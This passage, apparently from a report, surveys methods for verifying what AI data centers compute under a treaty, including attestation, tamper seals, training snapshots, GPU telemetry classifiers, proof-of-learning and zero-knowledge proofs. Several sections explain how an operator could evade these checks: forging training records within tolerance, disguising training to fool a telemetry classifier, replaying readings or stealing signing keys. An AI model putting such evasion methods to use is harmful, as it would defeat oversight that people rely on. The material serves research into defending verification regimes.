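Nuclear arms control has had a similar problem for decades. A monitoring party wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, and the host wants to keep its design secret. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron) explains that both parties need to trust the measuring equipment. The monitoring party needs authentication, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2001) defines as assurance that the equipment follows its design, works as designed, and contains no hidden features that could let undeclared material pass. The host needs certification, or confidence that the equipment is safe and neither stores nor transmits secrets.

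The weapons laboratories developed information barriers, devices that analyze a detailed measurement but show the inspector only a simple result, such as pass or fail. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) objects that the parties must then verify the barrier instead of the warhead. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that hidden functions in the electronics could leak secrets to the inspectors or pass fake warheads as real. Attestation has the same difficulty, because verifying what a data center ran then depends on verifying what is inside its processors.

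Researchers in arms control have responded by making the equipment simpler. One group proposed computers from the 1980s, whose parts are large enough to inspect. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* describes a system built from about 500 analog components, each around a centimeter in size. FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a method that protects the warhead's secrets without relying on electronics or software. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) still calls authentication an open problem, and notes that the process under the New START treaty was rather limited.

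An AI accelerator can't be built out of 500 large components, but a designer could keep the part that signs reports small and separate. Most of the security experts Baker and colleagues asked about this favored a region of the chip used only for security, which NVIDIA's GPUs lack. A small module is easier to inspect, but it relies on the rest of the chip for information about what software is running, so a hidden circuit elsewhere could send it false information. The design by Cankaya and colleagues avoids shared trusted processors.

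### Guards, cameras and seals

The most direct way to justify assuming that nobody tampers with the machine is to watch it. Large cloud companies already do this. A Google data center has armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. But those guards work for the operator, so a verifier would need its own people in the building, or cameras whose feed the operator cannot cut or replace with old footage.

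States have accepted comparable intrusions before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, allowed each other's inspectors close to missiles and warheads whose designs were secret. According to Baker and colleagues, host-country representatives accompanied the inspectors at all times. But a data center is busier than a missile base. Technicians replace failed chips, so inspectors would have to track each chip that enters or leaves the room.

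Guards also can't stop an operator from using a key copied before they arrived. The forum post describes a factory reset that gives an Intel processor a new identity, after which a verifier can reject reports under the old one. Inspectors could supervise such a reset on their first day, but it would not help if the operator had copied a secret that the manufacturer burned permanently into the chip, like the one Shen and Qin extracted from Milan. Their attack needs no physical access, so an operator could carry it out over the network while the inspectors watched the server.

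Tamper-evident enclosures require fewer people. The verifier puts the servers in boxes that show visible damage if someone opens them, and regularly inspects a random sample. Sampling works well if inspectors can tell that a box has been opened. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, a 2010 conference paper by specialists in finding security weaknesses, lists tamper-indicating seals among the measures most likely to become security theater, the security expert Bruce Schneier's term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. A state can buy the same boxes and secretly practice on them, so the verifier should have its own experts try to open and reseal the boxes before relying on them.

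### Linking a report to a building

An attestation report contains no evidence of where the hardware is, so a company could show inspectors a well-guarded server room while answering their requests from a machine in a workshop across town.

Rezabek and colleagues designed *Proof of Cloud* to close this gap. It adds a report from a second chip, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), whose certificate comes from the data center's owner. It links the two reports so the verifier can tell that both came from the same physical machine. The team built it on Google's servers with Intel TDX and proved that it prevents an operator from combining reports from different machines, even if the host's software is malicious.

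Their proof assumes that the data center is a disinterested third party, on the grounds that a cloud company caught attacking its own machines would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. In compute verification, the data center's owner is the suspect, so its certificate is weak evidence. An inspectorate could take over the cloud company's role by installing the TPMs, signing their certificates and guarding the room. The method would then link the report to the room again, but the room's security would still depend on the guards.

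An alliance also called Proof of Cloud sends people to check in person that a provider controls specific hardware. According to the forum post, this is the only one of the alliance's three planned levels in operation, and it does not scale because a witness has to verify each CPU. That is less of an obstacle for an inspectorate that already has staff on site, since 10,000 accelerators fit into 1,250 servers at eight per server. Intel has proposed an alternative, the Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that it controls a given processor. Because the statement comes from the operator, it helps customers who trust the operator but not a verifier who suspects the operator.

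### Changing who holds the keys

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, replaces the stored key with one that the chip regenerates from tiny accidental differences in its silicon. Two chips from the same production line produce different keys, and an attacker who probes the silicon tends to destroy the differences. Gloria Z sees PUFs as a way to bind identities to chips without trusting whoever generated the keys. The factory still has to record which key belongs to which chip, so representatives of both states would need to be present when it does. A PUF also does not help if a software flaw exposes the key while the chip is using it. The forum post describes a four-year research program for a PUF-based signing chip.

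Splitting the authority to sign limits the manufacturer's power more directly. Each report could require two signatures, one from an American security chip and one from a Chinese chip. Forging a report would then require the help of both manufacturers, or an operator able to extract both keys. This only works if each chip measures the software itself, because a second chip that signs the first one's measurement without checking it adds no protection.

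The forum post also points out that running the same job with several operators makes the result more trustworthy, because one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong result. But each additional party that holds a secret can leak it. A treaty could therefore spread signing keys among many parties, but should give as few as possible access to model weights or users' prompts.

### Open designs

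Publishing a chip's design lets both sides search it for back doors. OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square develop open designs for security hardware, and Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, such as Chromebooks. She thinks the difficulty of auditing hardware is the biggest problem for TEEs in AI governance, but that open designs solve much of it.

An open design partly restores the assumption that the chip has no hidden functions, but the parties must still use an electron microscope to confirm that the factory built what the design shows. Baker and colleagues add that a verifier would have to check that the open module actually controls the rest of the chip. A company could put a working Caliptra module on an accelerator without connecting it to anything important.

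Both sides would then have to make the new chips and replace the old ones. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data center GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. They think existing security features may be good enough despite their problems, but expect that without a major effort, methods built into AI chips will have flaws nobody can fix.

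## What could a chip record about its own work?

An attestation report shows which software a server loaded. To check a declaration that covers a whole month, the verifier also needs to know what the server did with that software, which the chip could log. An operator can tamper with logs as well as attestation reports, so most of the proposals combine logs with physical inspections, new hardware or both.

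### Snapshots of a model in training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that several later designs draw on. Its purpose is to detect large training runs that break a rule, such as a limit on total computing. It has three steps:

1. On the chip, firmware records snapshots of the model. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds part of the weights and updates them as training proceeds. At random moments the firmware pauses the chip, copies its weights to the operator's storage and hashes the copy. It keeps the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
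2. In the data center, the operator keeps a transcript of every training run, which consists of the training data in order, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. For each logged hash, the operator must produce the matching transcript, and the verifier tests whether that training would really have led to those weights.
3. In the supply chain, governments track chips from the factory onwards and keep a directory of their owners. The verifier uses it to pick chips for inspection.

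The snapshots can identify a training run because the data and settings determine the weights almost exactly. An operator would find it very hard to get the same millions of weights from a different run. The next section discusses the open problem of whether an operator could invent a false transcript that passes the verifier's tests. The snapshots have to come at random times because an operator who knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights just before it.

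Shavit proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips, either in the data center or at a neutral site, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its defenses and falsify the logs it sends. Inspectors would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for signs of tampering. The last check assumes that most attacks on hardware leave visible damage. The software attack on AMD's Milan processors leaves none, so inspectors could miss tampering by an operator who exploited a similar flaw in an AI chip.

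Snapshots also slow down training. In the calculations, Shavit assumes each chip takes one every ten days on average. With 6,000 chips in a training run, that is 600 snapshots a day, or one every 2.4 minutes. The chips work in step, so when one pauses for a snapshot, it may hold up the other 5,999. Shavit therefore wants snapshots to be as rare as the inspections allow.

### How many chips to inspect

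A chip provides evidence of a forbidden run only if it took part in the run and saved a snapshot while doing so. Suppose that the run uses K of the operator's C chips, that each chip saves r snapshots a day on average, and that the inspector looks at the last D days. The probability that a randomly drawn chip holds evidence is then

f = (K / C) × (1 − e^(−rD))

With r = 0.1 and D = 30, the second factor is 95%, so f is only slightly lower than the share of chips in the run. The verifier can put f into the sampling formula from the first section to find how many chips to inspect. Shavit did this for several past and projected models, assuming a year-long run on H100 chips and a 90% chance of catching it within 30 days of its end.

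| Model | Operations in training | H100s needed for a one-year run | Inspections a year if the operator has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | 19 | 132 | 13,300 | 1.33 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
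| Projected, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | – | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected, 10 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | – | – | 58 |

Larger runs are easier to catch because they use more of the chips. By the same formula, catching a run the size of PaLM at the company with 10,000 accelerators would take about 300 inspections a year, while catching the projected model with 1 trillion parameters would take about five.

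Because several operators could pool small shares of their chips for one secret run, the verifier would have to treat all the chips in the world as a single stock. Shavit estimates that with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. At the rate NVIDIA was shipping chips in 2023, the stock has probably grown past 10 million since, and the number of inspections needed grows in proportion to the stock.

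The scheme guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the legal limit. A snapshot taken early in a forbidden run does not prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped before reaching the limit. A ban on simulated minds would avoid this problem, since any snapshot of a running mind would be evidence if the verifier could recognize it. But the number of inspections needed would depend on how many chips the minds occupied. If they ran all year on ten of the company's 10,000 chips, the verifier would need about 2,400 inspections to have a 90% chance of finding one of them.

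### Jobs that have no weights

The company's weather simulation has no weights to hash and no training transcript to match. Shavit considers it harder to identify such work than to find weights in memory, because firmware has no straightforward way to tell neural-network training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling. Until somebody finds one, some chips must be exempt from logging, and the verifier can conclude only that no forbidden training took place on the chips the operator allowed it to monitor. The 1,000 weather chips in the example would probably be exempt, and an operator who wanted to run a simulated brain that was not a neural network would have good reason to run it on them.

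Inference is easier to record, since the firmware can hash the model's weights while the chip is using them. For everything else, Shavit suggests in a footnote that all chips could save occasional snapshots of their memory and code, so that the verifier could later tell training from other work.

That suggestion matters more for simulated minds than for Shavit's purpose. A hash of the chip's whole memory would commit the operator to the state of whatever program was running. The verifier could require the operator to explain each sampled snapshot and to supply a program that produces that state. It could treat any snapshot without a good explanation as a violation, so it would not need to know what a simulated mind looks like in memory. But it would have to understand each program well enough to judge the explanation, and a false explanation might be easier to invent for an unfamiliar scientific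 program than for a standard training run.

Shavit's proposed scheme needs chips that run only signed firmware and can prove which firmware they are running. Some AI chips may already have the necessary hardware, but many older ones do not. Manufacturers have used firmware to restrict their chips before, as when NVIDIA limited cryptocurrency mining on its GPUs.

### A certificate for every job

In an appendix, Baker and colleagues outline a more ambitious log, in which the chips sign a certificate for each job. When loading a job, the operator declares whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights and data will be. System software protected by secure boot then checks the declaration against the code and the movement of data. During training, for example, chips regularly combine their updates to the weights, which produces a recognizable exchange of data. The software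 either signs a certificate itself or signs a log for the verifier to test later.

The software cannot reliably identify training data and trained models just by tracking what enters the cluster before training and what leaves it afterwards. An operator could generate training data inside the cluster so that none enters it, or encode a forbidden model inside an innocent-looking output. Baker and colleagues therefore list checking code and the locations of models and data as an unsolved problem when the operator is trying to disguise them.

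A set of true certificates is no use for completeness if the operator can throw some of them away. Baker and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- The chip keeps a count of its certificates in storage that can only go up, for instance by permanently burning tiny fuses. The verifier asks for a signed copy of the count and compares it with the certificates it has received.
- Each certificate states how many chip-hours the job took, so missing certificates leave a gap in the total.
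- The chip slows down unless it receives regular confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

An operator might also connect chips without the logging software to chips that have it. To prevent this, chips with the software would have to verify each other's certificates before exchanging data. The software must also stay in place between checks, so the hardware could count every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware.

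The appendix lists several options for jobs that are not AI. The operator could move the work to ordinary processors, redo it with neural networks so that the AI checks apply, or agree with the verifier on a check for that particular program. The verifier could also examine the code and classify the job as non-AI.

The last option is risky if the aim is to rule out simulated minds. A brain simulation might correctly receive a "non-AI" certificate, and a verifier interested only in AI would have no reason to look further. If all non-AI work had to run elsewhere, any non-AI work on the accelerators would be a violation, which is simpler to check. But an operator could then run simulated minds on ordinary processors, probably more slowly, unless the verifier monitored those too.

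Developers have already published a limited version of workload certificates as open-source software. A version for a treaty would probably have to wait for more secure chips.

### Counts and licenses

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop in August 2024, compares four kinds of mechanism: reports on training and inference, checks on which chips are connected, checks on a chip's location, and licenses that a chip needs in order to run.

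The simplest report a chip could make is a signed count of how much it has computed, based on a meter for clock cycles or something similar. A more detailed report would classify the job, for instance as training or inference, and a still more detailed one would confirm facts about the model or its data. Only the count works equally well for every kind of program. It would include a weather simulation or a simulated brain without anyone having to recognize either. But it doesn't show which program used the cycles, and a cycle in which most of the chip waits for data counts as much as a busy one.

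Licenses also apply regardless of what the chip computes. A regulator issues a cryptographic key that expires after a certain amount of computing, and the chip then needs a new one. This would cap the chip's total computing but let the operator run anything within that limit. The cap could help a verifier establish the total from which to subtract declared work.

Limits on connections between chips look less useful for simulated minds than for AI training. Training a leading AI model requires fast links between many chips, so a regulator could hinder secret training by capping how many may exchange data. But a few compromised chips could still carry updates between AI clusters that are supposed to be separate. Simulated minds that each fit on one chip or server might not need such links.

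The workshop report presents all four mechanisms as needing more research, but some of their parts exist. It suggests restricting which chips may communicate by encrypting the traffic between them, which Blackwell chips can already do, and controlling who gets the keys. According to the report, some mechanisms may need only new firmware or drivers, which an operator could install much sooner than new chips.

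### A second processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would move the checks to a dedicated processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a "guarantee processor". Several AI chips could share an enclosure. The guarantee processor encrypts and signs the data that leaves the enclosure, so only the intended recipient can read it. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can communicate securely, which lets them support claims about a job spread over thousands of chips.

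The guarantee processor can record facts about a job for a verifier or, if its firmware includes rules, stop the chip from breaking them. It needs to be fast enough to check the data as it arrives. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor needs a reliable clock for rules that depend on time, a secure source of random numbers, and its own protection in case an attacker gets through the enclosure.

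The processor can run new checks after the chip has left the factory, so governments could update the rules without replacing the hardware. That would suit Saad's idea of a provisional ban on digital minds. At first, the rules might allow only approved programs. A later update could add a test for simulated minds, if somebody invented one.

A device that can enforce rules can also be abused. For example, a government that controlled its updates might use them to disable a rival's chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses safeguards such as requiring several parties to approve an update and keeping a baseline set of rules as a fallback.

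Aarne and Petrie also suggest that two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor to the same specification. The device would lock itself if the two processors' outputs differed. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the outputs, so Aarne and Petrie consider putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. Inspectors would watch the factories and examine a sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If 1,000 devices had been altered, inspectors sampling at that rate would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of them.

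IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* also argues for adding such a processor and enclosure to AI chips, partly because zero-knowledge proofs still require far too much computation to be practical for AI. Manufacturers might have a commercial reason to add the hardware. The workshop report notes that governments may have less need to restrict chip exports if they can monitor what buyers do with the chips, although they would have to be very confident in the monitoring.

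FlexHEG still seems to be a design without a public prototype. Aarne and Petrie expect that the first versions may be improvised for specific chips, and that governments would start with an interim standard based on existing technology. They think existing commercial security designs probably fall short of what rival states would accept, and that the enclosure may need to be redesigned. A version fit for a treaty is therefore likely to be years away, even if an improvised one arrives much sooner.

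### Recognizing training from a GPU's own readings

NVIDIA GPUs already report their temperature, power draw and similar readings through the company's management library, NVML. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether these readings are enough to tell that a chip is training a model. They took nine readings once a second: how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer. The readings contain no weights, prompts or code, and collecting them does not noticeably slow the chip. A more detailed method, which uses NVIDIA's profiling software, makes programs take at least 13 times as long to run.

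Rahman and Tajdari collected about 117 GPU-hours of readings in 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centers. The runs included ordinary training, inference, scientific simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idling. For each half-minute window, they calculated 166 features, such as average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. They trained a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, to detect whether the chip was training a model.

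The changes over time matter because a single measure can be misleading. In a separate test on one type of GPU, 101 of 286 settings for inference and similar work had the same ratio of calculation to memory traffic as training.

Over the whole collection, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the windows without training. If it did equally well in the example, it would wrongly flag about 120 of the company's 4,000 inference and weather chips in any given half-minute. A verifier could wait to see which chips the classifier flagged repeatedly, but chips running the same unusual program may all keep triggering the same false alarm.

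Rahman and Tajdari then tried to beat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they disguised training using 20 families of techniques and retrained the classifier after each round. Some disguises kept the chip's activity artificially low, while others imitated cryptocurrency mining or mixed a little training into a lot of inference. One disguise always evaded a classifier trained only on undisguised jobs. After retraining, the classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on.

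An operator could invent a disguise that the verifier has not seen, so Rahman and Tajdari also left each family of disguises out of the classifier's training data and tested the classifier on it. On average, it recognized 92.2% of the disguised training, but only about 43% in the hardest family. In that family, the evader used LoRA, which updates only a small set of added parameters, and mixed this training with other work. The evader also knew how the previous classifier worked. In one attack of this kind, the evader ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy put the probability of training below 30%.

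If the 43% means that the classifier flags 43% of half-minute windows, a chip that trains for weeks would still stand out against a false-alarm rate of 3%. But the 43% is an average over three variants, and a determined operator would use whichever one hid the training best. The test also involved a single GPU. The classifier recognized at least 99.6% of disguised training in every family that spread the work over several GPUs, which is how companies train large models.

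Training is hard to disguise because, for every piece of text, the chips have to calculate both an answer and how to change the model's weights, which takes about three times as much computing as the answer alone. An operator can spread this work out or hide it among other work, but this makes the run slower and more expensive. That may not deter someone running simulated minds, who has no trained model to finish by a deadline.

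The experiments have limits that matter for a treaty. They used no more than eight GPUs at a time and covered fewer than 20 types of non-AI program. The evaders used PyTorch, a standard programming framework, to disguise training, and didn't rewrite the low-level programs that run on the GPU. The classifier would probably put a brain simulation in the same category as other scientific computing, and would be correct to raise no alarm if the verifier only asked about training. If the simulated mind was a neural network that no longer learned, the classifier would presumably label it inference. Nobody can collect examples of simulated minds to train a better classifier on.

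### Who reads the counters

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. A customer who rents a GPU may be unable to change what the cloud company's software reads, but an operator who owns the GPU controls that software and could make up the readings. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that the operator could also replay readings from an authorized job while a hidden one runs. It describes Rahman and Tajdari's method as reliable when the operator is not an adversary. That gives too little credit to their tests of disguised training, but it is a fair warning about false readings, which they did not test.

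Rahman and Tajdari say that three protections are necessary. The verifier's software must read the counters from a source that the operator cannot alter, such as firmware protected by secure boot. The hardware must sign the readings with its own key and include a nonce. The monitoring software must also be attested, or the operator could replace the classifier with one that labels everything as inference.

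With this attested read path, the operator would have to change what the chip physically does to disguise its work, instead of editing a file. That would add the overhead Rahman and Tajdari measured. The operator could still forge the readings with a stolen signing key, just as it could forge an attestation report.

The classifier exists today, but there is not yet a trusted read path that a suspicious verifier could rely on. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that current GPUs provide little trusted telemetry, and explores timing and memory signals that do not depend on the manufacturer's counters. These signals can indicate that a GPU is busy even if the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer around it. The verifier could also use its own probe to measure the chip's power.

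For simulated minds, trustworthy readings would help most with chips that the company declares idle. An idle GPU draws little power and does almost no computation, so high readings would show that the declaration was false without the verifier having to recognize a mind. For the 1,000 chips declared to be running a weather simulation, the verifier could compare the readings with those from the same program on similar hardware. A large mismatch would justify an inspection, but a match would not prove that the chips were running the declared program.

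## Can an operator prove that it trained a model as it says?

An operator can prove this only partly. It can keep records that let a verifier repeat parts of a training run, but researchers have made false records that pass the published check, using a small fraction of the computation that real training takes. Cryptographic proofs do not have this weakness, but producing them is still far too slow for the whole training run of a large model.

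In the running example, the company says that 6,000 chips spent 30 days training a language model, which accounts for 4.32 million of the month's 7.2 million chip-hours. If the company could produce a convincing record of that training with 1% of the computing, it would have almost 4.3 million chip-hours left for something else.

### The record of a training run

Shavit's snapshot scheme needs a way to test whether a declared training run would have produced the logged weights. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known test, which was originally meant to settle disputes over stolen models and to let a model's owner check the work of outsiders who train it on their own machines.

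Training consists of many small steps. In each one, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates which changes to the weights would reduce the model's errors on them, and changes the weights slightly in that direction. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch. A proof-of-learning is a record of these steps with four parts:

- **Saved weights.** The operator stores a copy of the weights every k steps.
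- **The order of the data.** The record lists which examples went into each step.
- **Signatures of the data.** A hash of each batch prevents the operator from substituting other examples later.
- **Training settings.** These include the model's architecture and the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights.

Keeping the record takes little extra computing, since developers commonly save the weights once an epoch anyway. The operator encrypts the record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it. The dataset can stay private until the verifier asks for particular batches.

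The verifier first examines the starting weights. Without this check, a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that the stolen weights were a random start. Jia and colleagues use a statistical test to compare the starting weights with the random distribution the operator claims to have used. In their experiments with two image classifiers, the test could distinguish trained weights from random ones after an average of seven training steps for the smaller model and one for the larger.

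An operator that started from an existing model must supply a record for that model too, and so on back to a random start. This could be a problem for a company that builds on a public model whose developer never published a record.

### Repeating the largest updates

The verifier measures how far the weights moved between each saved copy and the next, and selects the Q largest movements in each epoch. For each of these, it loads the earlier copy, repeats the k steps with the recorded data and settings, and compares its own result, W′, with the operator's next saved copy, W. It accepts the interval if

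d(W′, W) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues chose the largest movements because honest training normally moves the weights a little at a time, whereas they expected a forged record to contain a jump somewhere.

If an epoch has S steps, the verifier repeats this share of the training:

Qk / S

The experiments used 200 epochs of 390 steps. Suppose that the operator saves the weights every 12 steps and the verifier checks five intervals in each epoch. The verifier then repeats 60 of every 390 steps, or about 15% of the training, and the operator has to store 6,500 copies of the weights. Saving them less often would need less storage but make each check longer. If the operator saved them once an epoch (k = 390), it would store only 200 copies, but checking even one interval per epoch would mean repeating the entire run.

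For the company's language model, 15% would be about 660,000 chip-hours, or more than 900 chips running for the month. A verifier could probably manage with much less. Developers often train large language models on most of their data only once, so choosing a fixed number of intervals from the whole run would make more sense than choosing a number per epoch.

### Why the results do not match exactly

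Even an honest record will not match the verifier's results exactly. Chips round the result of each calculation, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order in which they are added. Because a GPU works on many numbers at once, that order can vary from one run to the next. Each training step starts from the result of the last, so the differences build up.

Jia and colleagues measured how much this matters by dividing the distance between the original and repeated weights by the distance between two models trained separately. A value of 1 means the repeated model is no closer to the original than an unrelated one would be. The value was about 0.001 when they repeated one step at a time, but 0.955 when they repeated the smaller model's whole run with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. Software settings that make the calculations more repeatable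 reduced the whole-run value to 0.569, but they slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The larger model showed no such improvement.

A verifier therefore has to compare short stretches of training and set the tolerance δ above the rounding noise but well below the distance between unrelated models. The tolerance is the method's weak point, because the verifier accepts any difference smaller than δ, whether it came from rounding or from the operator. Jia and colleagues argued that forgery would save no computing, since working backwards from the finished weights to a plausible start takes at least as much computing as training forwards. But a forger need not reconstruct real training steps if invented ones fit within the tolerance.

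### False records that pass

The seven inventors of proof-of-learning and another researcher later attacked the method in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They found that an earlier attack by other researchers worked only when the verifier chose loose settings. Their own forgeries work across different settings and take far less computation than either the earlier attack or the training being faked.

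One type of forgery exploits the tolerance, δ. The forger does none of the claimed training but keeps each invented change to the weights within δ of what the verifier calculates. This forgery passed even when the verifier checked every update in the record. Another type exploits the rule for choosing which updates to check. A forger who knows that the verifier will pick the five largest updates in each epoch can carry out five real ones and invent the rest. In the experiments, this always misled a verifier who checked five.

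Fang and colleagues also tested a repair, in which the tolerance shrinks when the update is small. It stopped every known attack, but they do not claim that it would stop the next one. They argue that a guarantee would require three things that nobody knows how to provide:

- **The tightest workable tolerance.** They prove that there is a smallest tolerance that still accepts a chosen share of honest steps. But they cannot calculate it, because the noise depends on the operator's hardware and software.
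- **A representative sample.** There would have to be a small set of updates whose correctness guarantees that all the others are correct too. Choosing the largest updates does not provide this, and how to find such a set is an open problem in the study of how neural networks learn.
- **No shortcuts.** Somebody who already has the finished weights must be unable to find a valid series of steps leading to them for less than the cost of training. Whether such shortcuts exist is also an open question, because a large network has many possible solutions and many paths to each.

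They conclude that nobody can build a provably secure version without a better understanding of how deep learning works. But they found no practical attack that uses a shortcut to produce a fully valid record. Models they trained with the same setup but different random choices ended up with weights that were far apart, so a forger could not expect to reach somebody else's weights by chance.

The company in the example would start in a better position than the thief in these papers, who has only the finished weights. It has real records of its training and may only need to falsify part of them, for instance to leave out a forbidden dataset. To free up chips instead, it could invent a new training run that ends in the weights of a model it had trained the year before.

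### Fixed seeds and random checks

Two replies try to remove the features that forgers exploit. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a protocol for a blockchain that pays people to train models. The protocol assigns the random seeds, the numbers from which a training program generates random choices such as the order of the data. The verifier can then repeat those choices exactly and reduce the tolerance almost to zero. The protocol also selects at random which stages of the training to check, so a forger cannot know which stages to carry out honestly.

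The sampling formula from the first section applies here. If a run has 1,000 stages and the verifier repeats 50 of them, or 5% of the training, it has a 92% chance of catching an operator who falsified 5% of the stages. The chance is only 39% if the operator falsified 1%.

Zhao and colleagues aim to make cheating cost more than it earns, which they call incentive security, rather than to catch every cheat. Under their rules, the number of stages to check grows only with the logarithm of the number of epochs, and it need not grow at all if the trainer puts down a deposit about as large as the reward. Checking therefore takes less computation relative to training as runs get longer. The protocol also gives verifiers a reason to do their job when cheating is rare, since a paid verifier who expects to find nothing may otherwise approve everything without checking.

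The main technical doubt is whether fixed seeds remove enough of the noise. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that different machines may round numbers differently, and suggest calculating at high precision so that a very small tolerance is enough. AI chips get much of their speed from low precision, so this could make training considerably more expensive.

The economic argument also assumes that a cheating operator wants to be paid for training without doing it. Such an operator can save at most the cost of the training. One who wanted the chips for a secret model or a population of simulated minds might gain much more.

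In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed the other reply, proof-of-training-data. The operator commits to a random seed before training, which prevents it from later choosing a data order that suits a false record. A model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen, so the verifier can also test a saved copy of the weights on the batches supposedly used just before it was saved. If the model does no better on them than on batches from later in the run, the record is suspect.

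This test takes little compute because it only runs the model and doesn't repeat any training. In the experiments, the checks caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time, but forgers might later design attacks to evade these particular checks. The memory test also seems better at confirming that the operator used the declared data than at ruling out a small amount of undeclared data.

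### Proofs that need no repetition

A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both the tolerance and the repeated training. The operator publishes a commitment to the model's weights and attaches a proof to each result. The proof shows that the declared calculation gives that result when applied to the committed weights, without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds. The guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions, not on a chip's manufacturer, so stolen attestation keys would not affect it.

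To produce the proof, the operator first writes the calculation as a long list of equations between whole numbers, using arithmetic that wraps around at a large prime number. It then has to show that it knows values for all the intermediate results that satisfy every equation. Xia and colleagues describe three tools that do most of this work:

- **Commitments** fix the weights and intermediate results, and let the operator later prove facts about selected parts of them.
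- **The sumcheck protocol** handles large sums, which make up most of a neural network's work. It reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the operator has to give a consistent answer. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds, and an operator who lies about the total will almost certainly contradict itself along the way.
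- **Lookup tables** handle functions that are awkward to write as equations. The table lists every valid pair of input and output, and the operator proves that each pair it used is in the table.

Verification is quick, but producing a proof takes far longer than the calculation itself. AI chips get their speed from units that work with short, low-precision numbers, whereas the proofs need exact arithmetic on numbers that can be 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. To prove one step of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for a model with 7 billion parameters, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. It can run on a GPU with 80 gigabytes only because it handles one layer at a time.

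Training is harder to prove than inference because it has many steps, and each one adds a calculation of how to change the weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be practical for models like those behind today's chatbots. They report that an earlier system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, a run of 78,000 steps, as in Jia and colleagues' experiments, would take more than two years to prove.

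The following table gives that figure and others that Xia and colleagues collected. They warn that the results are not directly comparable, because the systems ran on different hardware and at different levels of security. A token is a word or part of a word.

| What the proof covers | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model once on a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds |
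| A whole generated answer | 270 million parameters | 0.7 to 0.9 seconds per token |
| One step of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added parameters | 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| One step of training an image classifier | VGG-11 | About 15 minutes |
| A finished model's score on a 512-token text chosen by an auditor | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the parts of the calculation covered |

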